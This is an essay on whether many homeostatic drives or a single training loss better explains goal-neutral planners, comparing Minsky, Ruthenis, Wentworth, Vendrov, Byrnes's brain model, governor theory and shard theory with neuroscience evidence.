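# Many homeostatic drives versus a single training loss as sources of goal structure

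## The question, and two accounts of how a goal-neutral planner could arise

Humans and other animals have many evolved motives, such as hunger, thirst, status and curiosity, which all act through one brain and one body. Language models get their dispositions from training, in which engineers adjust a network step by step to lower a measure of error or raise a score. These two arrangements may produce different goal structures, meaning what an agent pursues, how many separate ends it has, and how it ranks them, trades them off or switches between them. They may also affect whether an agent can plan for almost any end. People can do this even for ends that none of their ancestors had, possibly because their many motives had to share the same machinery.

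A woman moved to a city a month ago. At noon she is hungry and walks to a noodle bar behind the station. In the afternoon she is curious about a canal she glimpsed from the train, so she takes the tram that crosses it. In the evening she is worried about her standing among new colleagues, so she books a table at the restaurant most likely to impress them. She uses the same knowledge of streets, fares and opening hours for all three motives, and tomorrow she can use it for an errand she has never run before, such as finding a notary.

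A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the network an example, computes one number for how bad the output was, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered that number, and repeats. Unlike a system with many homeostatic drives, the network has no internal supply that can run low and no second objective that can take over from the first.

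### Terms

A drive is an inborn source of motivation, such as hunger or curiosity, that makes some outcomes rewarding or aversive. Homeostatic drives, such as hunger and thirst, grow as a bodily variable moves away from its set point, the level the body works to maintain, and fade as the variable returns. Thirst, for example, rises as the concentration of salt in the blood climbs above its set point. Other drives, such as curiosity and the wish for status, have no obvious level at which they are satisfied.

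Reward is a score for behaviour, and learning changes the behaviour to raise the score. An animal's brain produces its own reward. In AI training, reward comes from graders or from reward models, networks that predict the scores graders would give. A loss is a number that training lowers by adjusting a network's weights. Training for a language model starts with the next-token loss, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the word or word-piece that comes next in a text. Engineers with several objectives often combine them into one number before learning begins, a step called scalarisation.

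A world model is an internal representation that predicts what follows from a situation or an action. A planner takes a situation s and a goal g and returns actions that should reach the goal. It computes an action P(s, g), while a habit computes H(s) and has its goal built in. The woman's habit of turning left outside her office, for example, leads her only to noodles. A goal-neutral planner accepts a wide range of goals, so it can take on a new one without further learning. Arbitration is the process that decides which of several competing drives or goals controls action.

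Goal-neutrality comes in degrees. A thermostat can be set to any temperature, but only to a temperature. A route-finding program can plan a route to any address. The woman can pursue goals involving noodles, canals, notaries and much else, and this high degree of goal-neutrality is what needs explaining.

### What to compare a training loss with

Biology has two rough counterparts to a training loss, natural selection and the rewards an organism receives in its lifetime, but no exact one. The contrast between many drives and a single loss changes depending on which counterpart we choose.

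Natural selection, much like training, works by small steps without foresight and has a single criterion, which for selection is the spread of genes to later generations. In animals it produced many drives, none of which is a drive to spread genes. Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022), an essay on how trained agents come to have values, suggests this is because stone-age humans had no concept of a gene, so evolution could not make them want to spread genes, and the best it could do was make them want things that stood in for reproduction. If a loss acts on a network as selection acted on animals, training on a single loss could produce many goals, and the number of losses would tell us little about how many goals the network pursues.

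In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasts the pressures that shape animals with those that shape language models. For animals he lists a drive for homeostasis and self-preservation, drives for power, status and reproduction, survival responses such as fear and disgust, and curiosity and play. Language models also face more than one pressure. He lists the imitation of human text, then reward on sets of tasks, then selection by large-scale tests of which version users come back to. Karpathy also describes a difference unrelated to the number of drives. An animal faces many kinds of task and can die from failing at any of them, whereas a language model that miscounts the letters in a word carries on as before.

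The contrast between many drives and one loss is sharper for the rewards that teach a brain within one lifetime, because it describes a real difference in what the learner receives. These rewards have several sources, and their weight shifts with the state of the body. Food rewards a hungry animal, warmth rewards a cold one, and a friend's smile rewards a lonely person, but the same mouthful of food is worth less after a meal. A network trained on a fixed loss receives a number that the same rule computes throughout training.

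In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) rejects selection as a model for how AI systems gain abilities. He points out that the animals of one generation together perform billions of steps of learning, all of which is lost when they die, and that selection then changes the balance of traits only slightly. Gradient descent directly adjusts the network weights that hold the skill. Karpathy is wary of the biological comparison for a related reason. In an interview that Simon Willison excerpted on his weblog, he said "we're not actually running that process", referring to the process that made brains, because models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet.

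Pope's objection is stronger for abilities than for goals. An animal's offspring inherit its thirst but not its knowledge of where to find water. We should therefore look to selection for the origin of drives, and to learning within a lifetime for the mechanisms that develop around them. A claim about goal-neutral planners concerns both, because the genome could carry a disposition to build such a planner.

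### Three versions of the claim

The thought that many drives explain flexible planning can be very strong or rather mild, and different evidence counts against each version.

The strong form of the claim is that competing drives are necessary for a goal-neutral planner to arise. The question is therefore whether one could arise in an agent that never had more than one drive. If even one system with a single objective and no body clearly has a planner that accepts new goals, the claim is false, regardless of how animals' planners arose.

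It seems doubtful that putting several drives into one body is sufficient to produce a goal-neutral planner. A wasp must feed, build a nest and escape predators, yet much of its behavior follows fixed routines. An agent with several needs can evidently switch between such routines and plan very little.

The mildest version of the claim is that competing drives favour a goal-neutral planner, by making it more likely to arise or more useful relative to the resources it uses. No single animal or network can refute this. Testing it requires comparing agents that differ only in how many drives they have, and such comparisons are scarce because animals with more drives also tend to have larger brains and more complicated lives.

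### Conflict, shared knowledge and a shared search

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made an early argument from the fact that an animal's drives share one body. He pictures each drive as a small specialist. If each had its own organs, the animal would need a dozen sets of heads, hands and feet, which would need too much food and get in one another's way. Ants and bees come close to this arrangement, since a swarm is in a sense one individual with many bodies. Most animals let all their specialists use one set of organs. But a single body can move in only one direction at a time, so when several needs are urgent there must be some way to choose. Simply letting the most urgent need win can fail badly. If hunger and thirst are nearly equal, a bite of food makes thirst more urgent, a sip of water makes hunger more urgent, and the animal wears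 itself out walking between the two.

Knowledge raises the same problem as organs. A thirsty child learns to reach for a cup, and something must stop it from reaching for cups when it is lonely or cold. A separate memory for every goal would do that, but Minsky considers this too wasteful because most goals need the same kinds of knowledge about the world. If specialists shared a memory, however, one could rearrange it for its own goal and damage structures that others depend on. Minsky's solution is for specialists to use one another without understanding one another. In his example, Thirst has the information that water comes in cups but no means of getting one, so it must use two other agents, Find and Get. A routine that finds things for thirst can also find them for hunger, and in that respect it is a small goal-neutral device.

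Ruthenis builds a similar but more detailed model. He begins with an agent in some environment, a reward that depends on certain features of that environment, and a process that improves the agent in small steps. The process may be gradient descent, evolution or the reward circuitry of a brain. At the start, the agent already has a collection of heuristics, each of which maps some part of its picture of the world to a recommended action. Together they do much better than chance, earning perhaps half of the available reward.

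At first each heuristic has its own knowledge. One circuit detects cats, another detects mice, and they share no knowledge of what animals look like. But the presence of a cat changes the probability that a mouse is near, so an agent that combines the two circuits' knowledge predicts better than one that keeps it separate. Over training, small improvements in prediction add up to produce a single world model.

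Two heuristics may recommend actions that interfere with each other, and then one has to give way. One heuristic may also need to act whenever another does, and responding to the other takes less computation than repeating its calculation. Ruthenis proposes that a shared channel meets both needs. Each heuristic registers in it how strongly it is active, and some function of the channel's contents determines what the agent does. These strengths may be on different scales. If one heuristic ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 30 to 500, the second always overrides the first, even when the first matters more.

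The agent now has two structures with a consistent format, the world model and the channel. Ruthenis next adds a general-purpose search, which takes the world model and target values for some of the things in it, and returns the actions that would bring those things closest to their targets. Because both structures are already in a readable format, connecting the search to them takes few changes. The heuristics then start to control which problems the search solves. Ruthenis describes three ways they could do this and finds all of them in people. Pain determines which problem a person thinks about. Fear makes a person avoid plans that contain the feared thing. A sudden threat overrides the current plan and makes the person step back.

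The search is the least developed part of Ruthenis's model. He assumes that the environment is too complex for fixed heuristics and that the improving process has therefore just built a search into the agent. He does not derive the search from collisions between heuristics. In a footnote he calls the process that settles these conflicts a plausible origin for the search, but he sets the matter aside to keep the model neutral about origins. Among his open questions he lists three possible origins: the conflict-resolution process, a single heuristic, and the world model, for instance the part that represents how other people think.

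A commenter on the essay takes a firmer position, suggesting that pressure towards simplicity will lead heuristics to reuse each other's machinery for deliberation, and that this is part of how the general search forms. An agent should not end up with five heuristics that each work out, in slightly different ways, whether it can cross the room. On this view, the search grows out of the parts the heuristics share, so no separate step is needed to form it.

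This comes closer than anything in the essay itself to saying that many competing motives produce a goal-neutral planner, but it falls short in two respects. The agent in Ruthenis's model has only one reward function, and the competition inside it is between heuristics, not motives. Heuristics can conflict even in an agent that has a single aim and no separate drives such as hunger and thirst. For example, a chess player's habits of guarding the queen and pressing the attack often conflict.

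Settling a conflict between drives doesn't require a plan either, because a channel that compares their strengths can pick the strongest without predicting anything. Planning is worthwhile when no single heuristic would have recommended the best answer. The woman in the city could let hunger and curiosity compete and follow the stronger, but if there is a tram stop with a noodle stall on the canal bank, she will find it only by giving both goals to a process that looks ahead. How strongly conflict between drives favours a planner therefore depends on how often such combined solutions exist, which depends on the agent's environment as much as on its drives.

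Ruthenis also thinks that once the search is in place, it studies the heuristics, works out what each one tends to bring about, and merges these aims where it can. A man who grew up with expensive cars and silk pillows may conclude that he valued high status all along, and would then trade the cars for a yacht. The order of events can affect the result. Someone who reads about spiders for years before living among them may settle on liking them at a distance, while someone who encountered the facts and the fear together might have ended up ambivalent. Aims with nothing in common, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion about commas, may never merge. Ruthenis expects long-run pressure towards a few abstract goals, or even a single one. The same commenter strongly disagrees, and sees no reason why the heuristics should lose control to the search at all. Ruthenis gives every heuristic at least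 a small say in the merged aims, and remarks that this is basically the view of shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) summarises that theory as the idea that human values are influences on decisions that particular contexts switch on.

### Subproblems as goals

Another account of how a goal-neutral planner could arise does not require competition between motives. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) starts from the range of things one person can do on request. Within a couple of years, a colleague had built a prototype of an office, found housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a website and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. He did most of these once. Wentworth calls this ability general-purpose search, which is another name for a goal-neutral planner, and defines it as a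 process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it.

His central argument is that even an agent with a single fixed goal would benefit from a planner that can plan for other goals. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a good algorithm finds routes from Los Angeles to places on the way, such as San Francisco, Sacramento or Portland, and builds on those instead of listing and comparing complete routes. Getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento is a problem of the same form as getting to Seattle, so the same method can solve both if it can take a new destination as input.

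A*, the standard route-finding algorithm, records two numbers for every place n it has reached: the distance travelled so far, g(n), and an estimate of the distance still to go, h(n). It always extends the route with the smallest sum g(n) + h(n). The estimate is usually the straight-line distance to the destination. Changing the destination from Seattle to Denver changes h but not the road map.

Wentworth generalises this last point. Solving a problem with most of its constraints left out gives guidance for the full version, and this works for many kinds of problem. A person planning a trip to the shops may first look only at her calendar and pick a free hour, then consider which shop is close and how to get frozen food home before it melts. If her time is scarce, she can start the same way when planning meetings, holidays and exercise. Such rules of thumb depend much more on the surroundings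 than on the goal, because the constraints that matter most (time, money, the speed of travel) recur across goals. This is why the newcomer's knowledge of the city could serve goals as different as lunch and reputation.

Wentworth adds two pressures to the argument from subproblems. He holds that training and evolution tend to favour compact solutions, and that agents facing varied problems need general ones. A few reusable parts are more compact than many specialised parts. He takes this point about compactness from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper argued that training may produce networks that themselves search for ways to meet an objective, because a short procedure for finding good behaviour can replace a long list of good behaviours.

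Suppose a planner takes P parameters to encode and a goal takes q, with q much smaller than P. An agent with k kinds of goal needs k × P parameters if each kind has its own planner, and P + k × q if they all share one. For P = 1,000, q = 10 and k = 4, the totals are 4,000 and 1,040. A general planner will usually be larger than a specialised one, so sharing saves parameters only when k is big enough. This is true whether k counts drives, as in Minsky's argument, or the different subproblems on the way to one end. A person has perhaps a dozen drives but faces hundreds of subproblems in a busy week, so if sharing is what produces a goal-neutral planner, subproblems are most of the reason to share.

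Recursion makes a planner only as general as the subproblems it solves. In the route example, every subproblem on the way to Seattle is another place to reach, so the resulting planner can take any city as its goal but is useless for settling a neighbour's complaint. Wentworth needs varied problems as well as recursion to explain a planner as general as his colleague.

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Ruthenis gave a further reason, which Wentworth agreed had been missing. Agents in the real world often face situations they have never met before, so they cannot have memorised a response. Where failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards generality. Ruthenis suspects that human intelligence arose because selection favoured the ability to thrive in entirely new environments. Ruthenis, who proposed the model with colliding heuristics, thus locates the main pressure in the environment.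 *The Road to Wanting*, on the companion website to the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly explains that evolution keeps producing animals that behave as though they want things because general strategies for reaching an outcome worked against a wider range of obstacles.

A biological proposal also traces goal-directed thought to a single kind of task. In *Animal Foraging and the Evolution of Goal-Directed Cognition* (2006), Thomas Hills starts from area-restricted search, in which an animal searches closely where it has just found food and ranges further when it has not. Dopamine and glutamate regulate this behaviour in very distantly related animals, and similar mechanisms in the vertebrate basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control both movement and thought. Hills infers that the control of attention and thought evolved from the control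 of foraging, and that its other uses came later. The similarity of these mechanisms across species is stronger evidence for common descent than for what selected for the later uses.

### Compactness and its critics

Ivan Vendrov had criticized the argument from compactness shortly before Wentworth wrote. His *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) distinguishes two senses in which a program can be "simple". It can be short, or it can take little computation to run. Kolmogorov complexity, the usual measure of length, is the size of the shortest program that does the job, and it ignores running time. Bogosort, which shuffles a list repeatedly until it happens to be in order, is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to be practical.

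A network in training is under the opposite constraint. Vendrov imagines a budget of at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Gradient descent finds the weights that perform best within that budget and does not reward a short description. Searching uses computation that a good direct rule could have used. Vendrov therefore thinks training is more likely to produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics than a search. He allows for exceptions in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as mazes that change at random.

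He makes another exception for evolution. A genome holds far less information than a list of a brain's connections would, so selection favours short descriptions. Current networks have so many weights that they face no such bottleneck. Pressure towards compactness may therefore have given animals a shared planner even if it is weak in gradient descent. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished essay directed at the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues more broadly that natural selection had properties that led it to produce an inner optimiser, an agent with its own search and aims, and that deep learning lacks those properties.

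In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov restated the point in technical terms. Gradient descent with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, finds solutions with a small sum of squared weights, which is not the same as a short description. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that small weights and short descriptions may be nearly equivalent. By his analysis, solutions that use fewer independent features occupy broader regions of weight space, where training is more likely to end up, and the number of features is itself a kind of complexity. He presented this as a sketch and was not sure that it matched Kolmogorov complexity, so the disagreement remained unresolved.

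Vendrov accepted that recursion creates a strong bias towards general search, but only in recurrent networks, which run the same weights repeatedly. The transformer, which today's language models use, passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights. A planning routine in the tenth layer is not available in the thirtieth unless training builds it twice. This objection was serious in 2022 but is somewhat weaker now, because language models write out long passages of reasoning before they answer. Every pass through the network uses the output of earlier passes, so the same weights can work on one subproblem after another. Ruthenis had already observed that a network with frozen weights can continue reasoning by chaining passes together.

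Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly because they define "search" differently. Vendrov means a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best, so a person who solves a problem with a good analogy and two or three tries hardly counts as searching. Wentworth means any process that solves problems from a broad class. A goal-neutral planner needs to search only in Wentworth's sense, and it may consider a single candidate as long as it can take a new goal. Vendrov's objection about how much computation search takes therefore applies most to planners that work through many possibilities, and less to those that reach a plan in a few steps. He later wrote that Wentworth's examples of general methods for producing heuristics had moved him substantially towards expecting searches like A* inside trained networks.

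### What each account predicts

Ruthenis and Wentworth agree about many agents. Their accounts are easier to tell apart if we take the purest form of the argument from conflict, in which competing drives give rise to the planner, and vary the number of goals separately from the variety of problems.

| Agent | If competing drives are the source | If subproblems and varied problems are the source |
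|---|---|---|
| One goal, the same task every time | A fixed routine | A fixed routine |
| One goal, varied problems | At most a planner tied to that goal | A planner that accepts every kind of subgoal the problems throw up |
| Several drives, unchanging surroundings | A shared planner | Fixed routines and a way to arbitrate between them |
| Several drives, varied problems | A goal-neutral planner | A goal-neutral planner, with most of its generality owed to the problems |

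Humans belong in the bottom row, where both accounts predict what we find, so the human case cannot decide between them. A better test is an agent with one goal and varied problems. If its planner will accept a goal that it never had in training, competing drives are not necessary for a goal-neutral planner. Ruthenis's model, as he wrote it, agrees with Wentworth's account here, because the search in it arises from a complex environment and the agent has only one reward. Vendrov's argument allows for an agent that instead handles its varied problems well with many heuristics and has no planner that could be given a different goal.

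An animal or simulated creature with several drives and a simple, stable habitat can test whether multiple drives are enough to produce a goal-neutral planner. If it manages by switching between routines, its competing drives have produced only arbitration. To show that drives at least favour a planner, an experimenter would have to add a second need to an agent without changing its surroundings, and find that the agent became better at reaching goals that serve neither need.

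## A proposed division of the human brain into a learner and a set of innate drives

Human behaviour alone cannot show whether many drives or varied problems gave people a flexible planner, but the layout of the brain offers more clues. If one planner serves every drive, some connection must let hunger, fear or the wish for approval direct it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a detailed account of that connection in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series about how to make an AI safe if it learns as the brain does. The 2026 revision divides the brain into a large part that learns and a small part that supplies the motives.

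### The learning and steering subsystems

The learning subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes thinks it learns from scratch. Early in life its outputs are useless to the animal, perhaps just random twitches, and experience gradually turns it into a world model and a planner.

The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify most of its wiring. It runs reflexes such as vomiting and goosebumps, and it sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. When an animal is short of food, for example, the steering subsystem makes it feel hungry, makes food rewarding, reduces fertility and dulls pain. Byrnes suggests that people learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their similar learning algorithms receive different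 rewards.

In this model, a drive is one component of the reward. People acquire explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, through learning, and no circuit in the hypothalamus represents debt. People can therefore have far more goals than drives.

In this arrangement, genes cannot wire an innate reaction to a concept that the cortex learns, because nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent it. Byrnes argues that this is why the steering subsystem has simple senses of its own, such as a visual area called the superior colliculus, in addition to the more capable ones in the cortex. Genes can wire a mouse's brainstem to make it run when an expanding dark shape, usually a bird, appears overhead. But simple senses cannot detect a debt or a reputation, so they don't solve the problem for abstract concepts.

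### Shame in front of a colleague

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone illustrates the difficulty with the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of someone whose work he admires, although his brainstem has no representation of scientists or admiration. Byrnes explains this with learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in and around the striatum, and each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the one that produces goosebumps or tears.

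A simple predictor of this kind would multiply the activity xᵢ of each neuron that feeds it by a weight wᵢ and add up the results to get a guess, ŷ = Σ wᵢxᵢ. When the real signal y arrived, each weight would change by η(y − ŷ)xᵢ, where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The predictor would come to rely more on neurons whose activity helps to predict the signal and less on the others. After years of scoldings and awkward silences, the predictors for stress reactions would respond to the thought that a respected person has noticed a mistake, even though no gene specifies that thought.

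The scientist's brain would then go through the following loop:

1. His cortex produces a thought, such as "she saw that my figure was wrong".
2. The thought assessors turn it into predictions that the steering subsystem can use, for instance that he is about to blush and feel bad.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information, such as pain, hunger and the sight of a face turned towards him. It sets off bodily reactions and produces a valence, a single signal of how good or bad the current thought is.
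4. Because the valence is negative, the cortex drops the thought and tries others. "Say nothing" may also feel bad. "Correct the figure and thank her" feels better, so it persists and starts to control what he says.
5. Her smile or frown produces new signals, which train the assessors and the planner.

The steering subsystem may also override the learned guess about valence. Byrnes uses this to explain why salt-deprived rats eagerly approach a salty taste they used to dislike.

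Some evidence suggests that animals consider options one after another, as in the fourth step. Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) recorded from the hippocampus of rats stopped at a fork in a maze, and found that neurons representing places ahead became active for one route and then for the other. The thought assessors are more speculative. Marblestone, who supports the theory, says that neither their anatomy nor their algorithms are fully worked out.

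If Byrnes is right, many drives and a single reward differ less than they appear to, because valence combines the drives into one signal before the planner receives it. One number can still lead an agent to pursue several ends. Suppose an agent has eight hours to divide between food and status, and its reward is log f + log s, where f and s are the hours spent on each. An extra hour on food adds about 1/f and an extra hour on status adds about 1/s, so the best division is four hours each.

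### The case for many training signals

In 2016, Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that evolution had given the brain many specific training signals, which might train different parts of the cortex. In his essay, Marblestone explains that survival and reproduction could not serve as training signals themselves, because an animal that dies from a mistake cannot learn from it. Evolution instead produced rewards for things that tend to help animals survive and reproduce, such as warmth, play, exploration and attention to faces.

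His first piece of evidence is the distribution of cell types. Several teams have catalogued the cells of the whole mouse brain by their active genes and found thousands of types. Chen and Macosko (2026) review these atlases in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of cell types. The learning regions share mostly the same types, with modest local variations.

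Chen and Macosko describe the relation between the number of types T and the number of neurons N as a power law, T = cNᵃ, and report that a is below 1 for the learning regions and above 1 for the steering regions. With invented exponents as an example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if a were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if a were 1.2. Learning regions thus grow mostly by adding more cells of the same types. Chen and Macosko suggest that this is how the human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years.

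The atlases are good evidence that the two sets of regions differ. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring their explanation of the difference and helping with the writing, so their explanation is not independent support for his view. More cell types also don't necessarily mean more drives. Swallowing, for example, requires precisely timed contractions of dozens of muscles and adjustments for breathing, so it could account for many cell types without adding any motive.

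Stimulation experiments provide a more direct link to drives. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or the need for air. In a few human patients, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus or midbrain produced despair or shame. Stimulating a region that doesn't represent concepts such as "colleague" can therefore produce shame, as Byrnes's model requires. However, a current applied to the hypothalamus can also affect its connections to other regions.

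Marblestone's second example is the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. This is strong evidence that even a small brain can have many training signals. It also counts against the idea that many signals are enough to produce a brain that can plan for almost any goal, since flies are far less flexible than humans.

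Song learning shows that reward can depend on a learned standard. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the performance stays fixed. Researchers have established that the signals depend on memory and social setting, but the claim that a thought assessor computes them is Byrnes's interpretation. A bird could use such a signal to perfect its song without being able to plan for anything else.

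### Which drives have a set point?

*The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), by the bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold, argues that all basic drives are homeostatic. They start with the example of a thermostat. If it is set to 72°F and the room is at 68°F, the error is −4°F, and the furnace runs until the error is zero. They think the brain has many such controllers, which they call governors, and that emotions are the error signals. Thirst fits this pattern well, with a set point of about 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram for dissolved particles in the blood.

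Slime Mold Time Mold compare arbitration between governors to a vote. A governor gets more votes when its error is large, and perhaps also when it predicts that an action will change its error a lot. The action with the most votes wins if its total passes a minimum and it leads by a sufficient margin. If drinking coffee has 151 votes and running for the bus has 152, the margin is too small, so the person stands still and misses the bus.

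In *Re SMTM* (2025), Byrnes agreed that identifying the innate drives should be a priority for neuroscience, but he doubted that they all work like thermostats. His main example was hunger. A hormone from an empty stomach makes one well-studied group of neurons in the hypothalamus more active, and hormones from a full gut and from fat cells make it less active. These neurons affect pain tolerance, heat production, the feeling of hunger and the appeal of food. This is feedback, but the neurons don't obviously compare a single measurement with a single target. The body defends its energy supply, so hunger is a homeostatic drive, but "set point" is a looser description of hunger than of thirst.

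Byrnes also thinks that drives influence voluntary action by supplying rewards to a common learner, rather than by voting on plans directly. He gives the example of someone who drinks less now to avoid needing a toilet later, even though the bladder's error signal is still zero. The example is weaker than it looks, because the bloggers had already allowed governors to vote against errors they predict, as when a person who feels no pain avoids a hot stove. Byrnes's better argument is that people know many things, such as how to spell, that belong to no particular drive. A shared world model could naturally hold this knowledge, but it is unclear where a collection of governors would keep it.

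The two sides also disagree about whether reward is a useful idea. Slime Mold Time Mold point out that a first doughnut after work is pleasant but a hundredth would be horrible, so nothing is always rewarding. Byrnes replies that reward is a signal in the brain, and that this signal can depend on whether the person is hungry.

Loneliness has stronger biological evidence as an innate drive than the other social drives do. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus through which isolation creates an unpleasant state that makes a mouse seek company. Once back with others, the mouse interacts more than usual, which suggests that its brain regulates the amount of contact. Byrnes accepts the circuit as one of the few well-demonstrated cases of an innate homeostatic drive. The mouse findings don't establish whether people have the same circuit.

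Status is harder to explain as a drive with a fixed target. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that shame is the error signal when status is too low, but they also say that people want their status to stay reasonably high and sometimes to rise. Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a drive to feel liked or admired, which would lead people to seek status and follow norms. He does not think there is a drive for status as such. *Social drives 1* divides the circuit behind the drive he proposes into four streams of reward, one of them for approval. The proposal depends on neurons that track whether another person is a friend or an enemy, and in a discussion below *Social drives 2* Byrnes said that, as far as he knew, nobody had found them.

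A commenter in that discussion reasonably objected that approval might explain why people continue to punish those who break norms, but not how the practice began, since at first nobody would have expected to be admired for it. Byrnes answered that punishment may have started with ordinary conflicts of interest. People may then have learned that anger at an act shows how much one dislikes it, which would have made anger a way to win the approval of others who disliked it too. The commenter found this plausible, but the mechanism remains speculative.

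Even Slime Mold Time Mold treat curiosity as an exception, because it often grows when a person acts on it. They suggest that it favours actions whose effects the governors are least able to predict. Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive may be essential early in learning but unnecessary later, once a person has learned that information is useful. An engineer who wants a better solar cell will look for surprising results even if surprises are not rewarding in themselves.

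These questions are hard to settle by watching what people do. Slime Mold Time Mold favour a test from the control theorist William Powers, in which an experimenter disturbs a variable and checks whether behaviour restores it. If people had a drive to look at animals, for example, someone kept from the zoo would watch geese in the park. Byrnes objects that learning could produce the same pattern. If iodine-deficient people preferred iodised salt, they might have an innate drive for iodine or have learned that such salt made them feel better. He would be convinced by a specific group of cells whose connections and response to manipulation matched its proposed function.

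Some needs appear to have no drive. As far as anyone knows, sailors with scurvy did not crave lemons, even though they were dying from a lack of vitamin C. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that our ancestors got enough of the vitamin from ordinary diets that they didn't need such a drive. Once people know about the deficiency, they can plan to avoid it by packing fruit for a voyage. The planner can pursue this goal without having been trained by a vitamin C drive, though the wish to stay well presumably supplies the motive.

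Being able to make a plan is different from being motivated to carry it out. Slime Mold Time Mold observe that a term paper is hard to write because no governor supports it, and that it becomes easier when it is likely to bring praise or impress an attractive classmate. Byrnes likewise suspects that self-control comes from drives such as the wish for approval. People may therefore have a planner that can be given almost any goal, while their drives limit which plans they follow for long.

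### Shard theory

Like Byrnes's model, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory (2022) assumes that the cortex learns from scratch, partly by predicting what it will experience next, and that simple innate circuits reward it. Shard theory gives what the brain has learned more control over decisions than Byrnes's model does. In an example from a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a person's reward circuits respond to a friend's smile and strengthen the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet or to tell a joke. The resulting influence on later decisions is called a shard, and it is strongest in situations like those in which it formed.

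Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who drinks juice. Sugar is rewarding when she is hungry, so she first learns to reach for a juice pouch in front of her. Once she has a rough model of the room, she may turn round, see a pouch and grab it, and the reward then strengthens her tendency to turn as well. Eventually she can plan to get juice that is out of sight. By this stage the juice shard favours plans that lead to juice according to her world model, rather than plans to stimulate the sugar circuit directly, because thoughts about that circuit did not lead to the earlier rewards.

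Different shards bid for different plans, much as Slime Mold Time Mold's governors vote for actions. But governors are innate and defend a bodily or social variable, whereas shards are learned and can concern almost anything. One crude reward can produce many shards. Because shards form from past rewards, they could explain why someone would ruin a pair of shoes to rescue a drowning child nearby but would not give the price of the shoes to save a distant one, since most past rewards for helping involved people who were present. They could also explain why someone on a diet avoids the sweet aisle, where the shard for sweets would be strongest.

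On this account, conflict between drives helps produce the planner, but its role is limited. A baby who dithers between the juice and an adult, like Minsky's hungry and thirsty animal, will get neither, so learning favours coherent plans. Pope and Turner think most of the planning machinery comes from learning to predict, including predicting the effects of one's own movements. Several rewards then shape how the baby uses that machinery.

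The theory explains familiar behaviour more readily than it predicts anything new. For instance, it is not obvious how simple rewards would produce romantic jealousy. *Shard Theory*, a later review of the relevant psychology and neuroscience, found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles known forms of learning such as conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to the situations where people acquired them. For example, a person who decides on reflection that distant children matter as much as nearby ones may start giving to them without ever having seen them smile.

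### How much of the planner is shared?

John Duncan and colleagues have produced some of the best evidence that people use the same brain regions for different problems. In brain scans, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal cortex becomes more active as many kinds of task get harder, including arithmetic, remembering locations and suppressing a habitual response. Duncan calls these regions the multiple-demand network. In a 2010 study of 80 patients with brain injuries, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues found that patients with more damage inside the network had lost more fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while damage elsewhere predicted little of the loss.

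These results make it unlikely that people have a completely separate problem-solver for each type of task. They do not directly show that different drives share one, because the experiments varied the task but not the motive. A volunteer who does sums and then remembers locations is probably trying to please the experimenter both times. A better test would give people the same planning problem when they are hungry, lonely or curious, make solving it satisfy that drive, and compare which brain regions they use. The lesion results also concern how adult brains work, so they cannot show whether competition between drives created the network.

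Cortical uniformity, the similarity of structure across the cortex, is further evidence for a general learner. Areas that handle vision, language and mathematics contain mostly the same cell types, so they probably differ mainly because of their inputs and training. But a uniform learner can still develop specialised parts. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found that language areas close to the multiple-demand network respond strongly to sentences and hardly at all to arithmetic.

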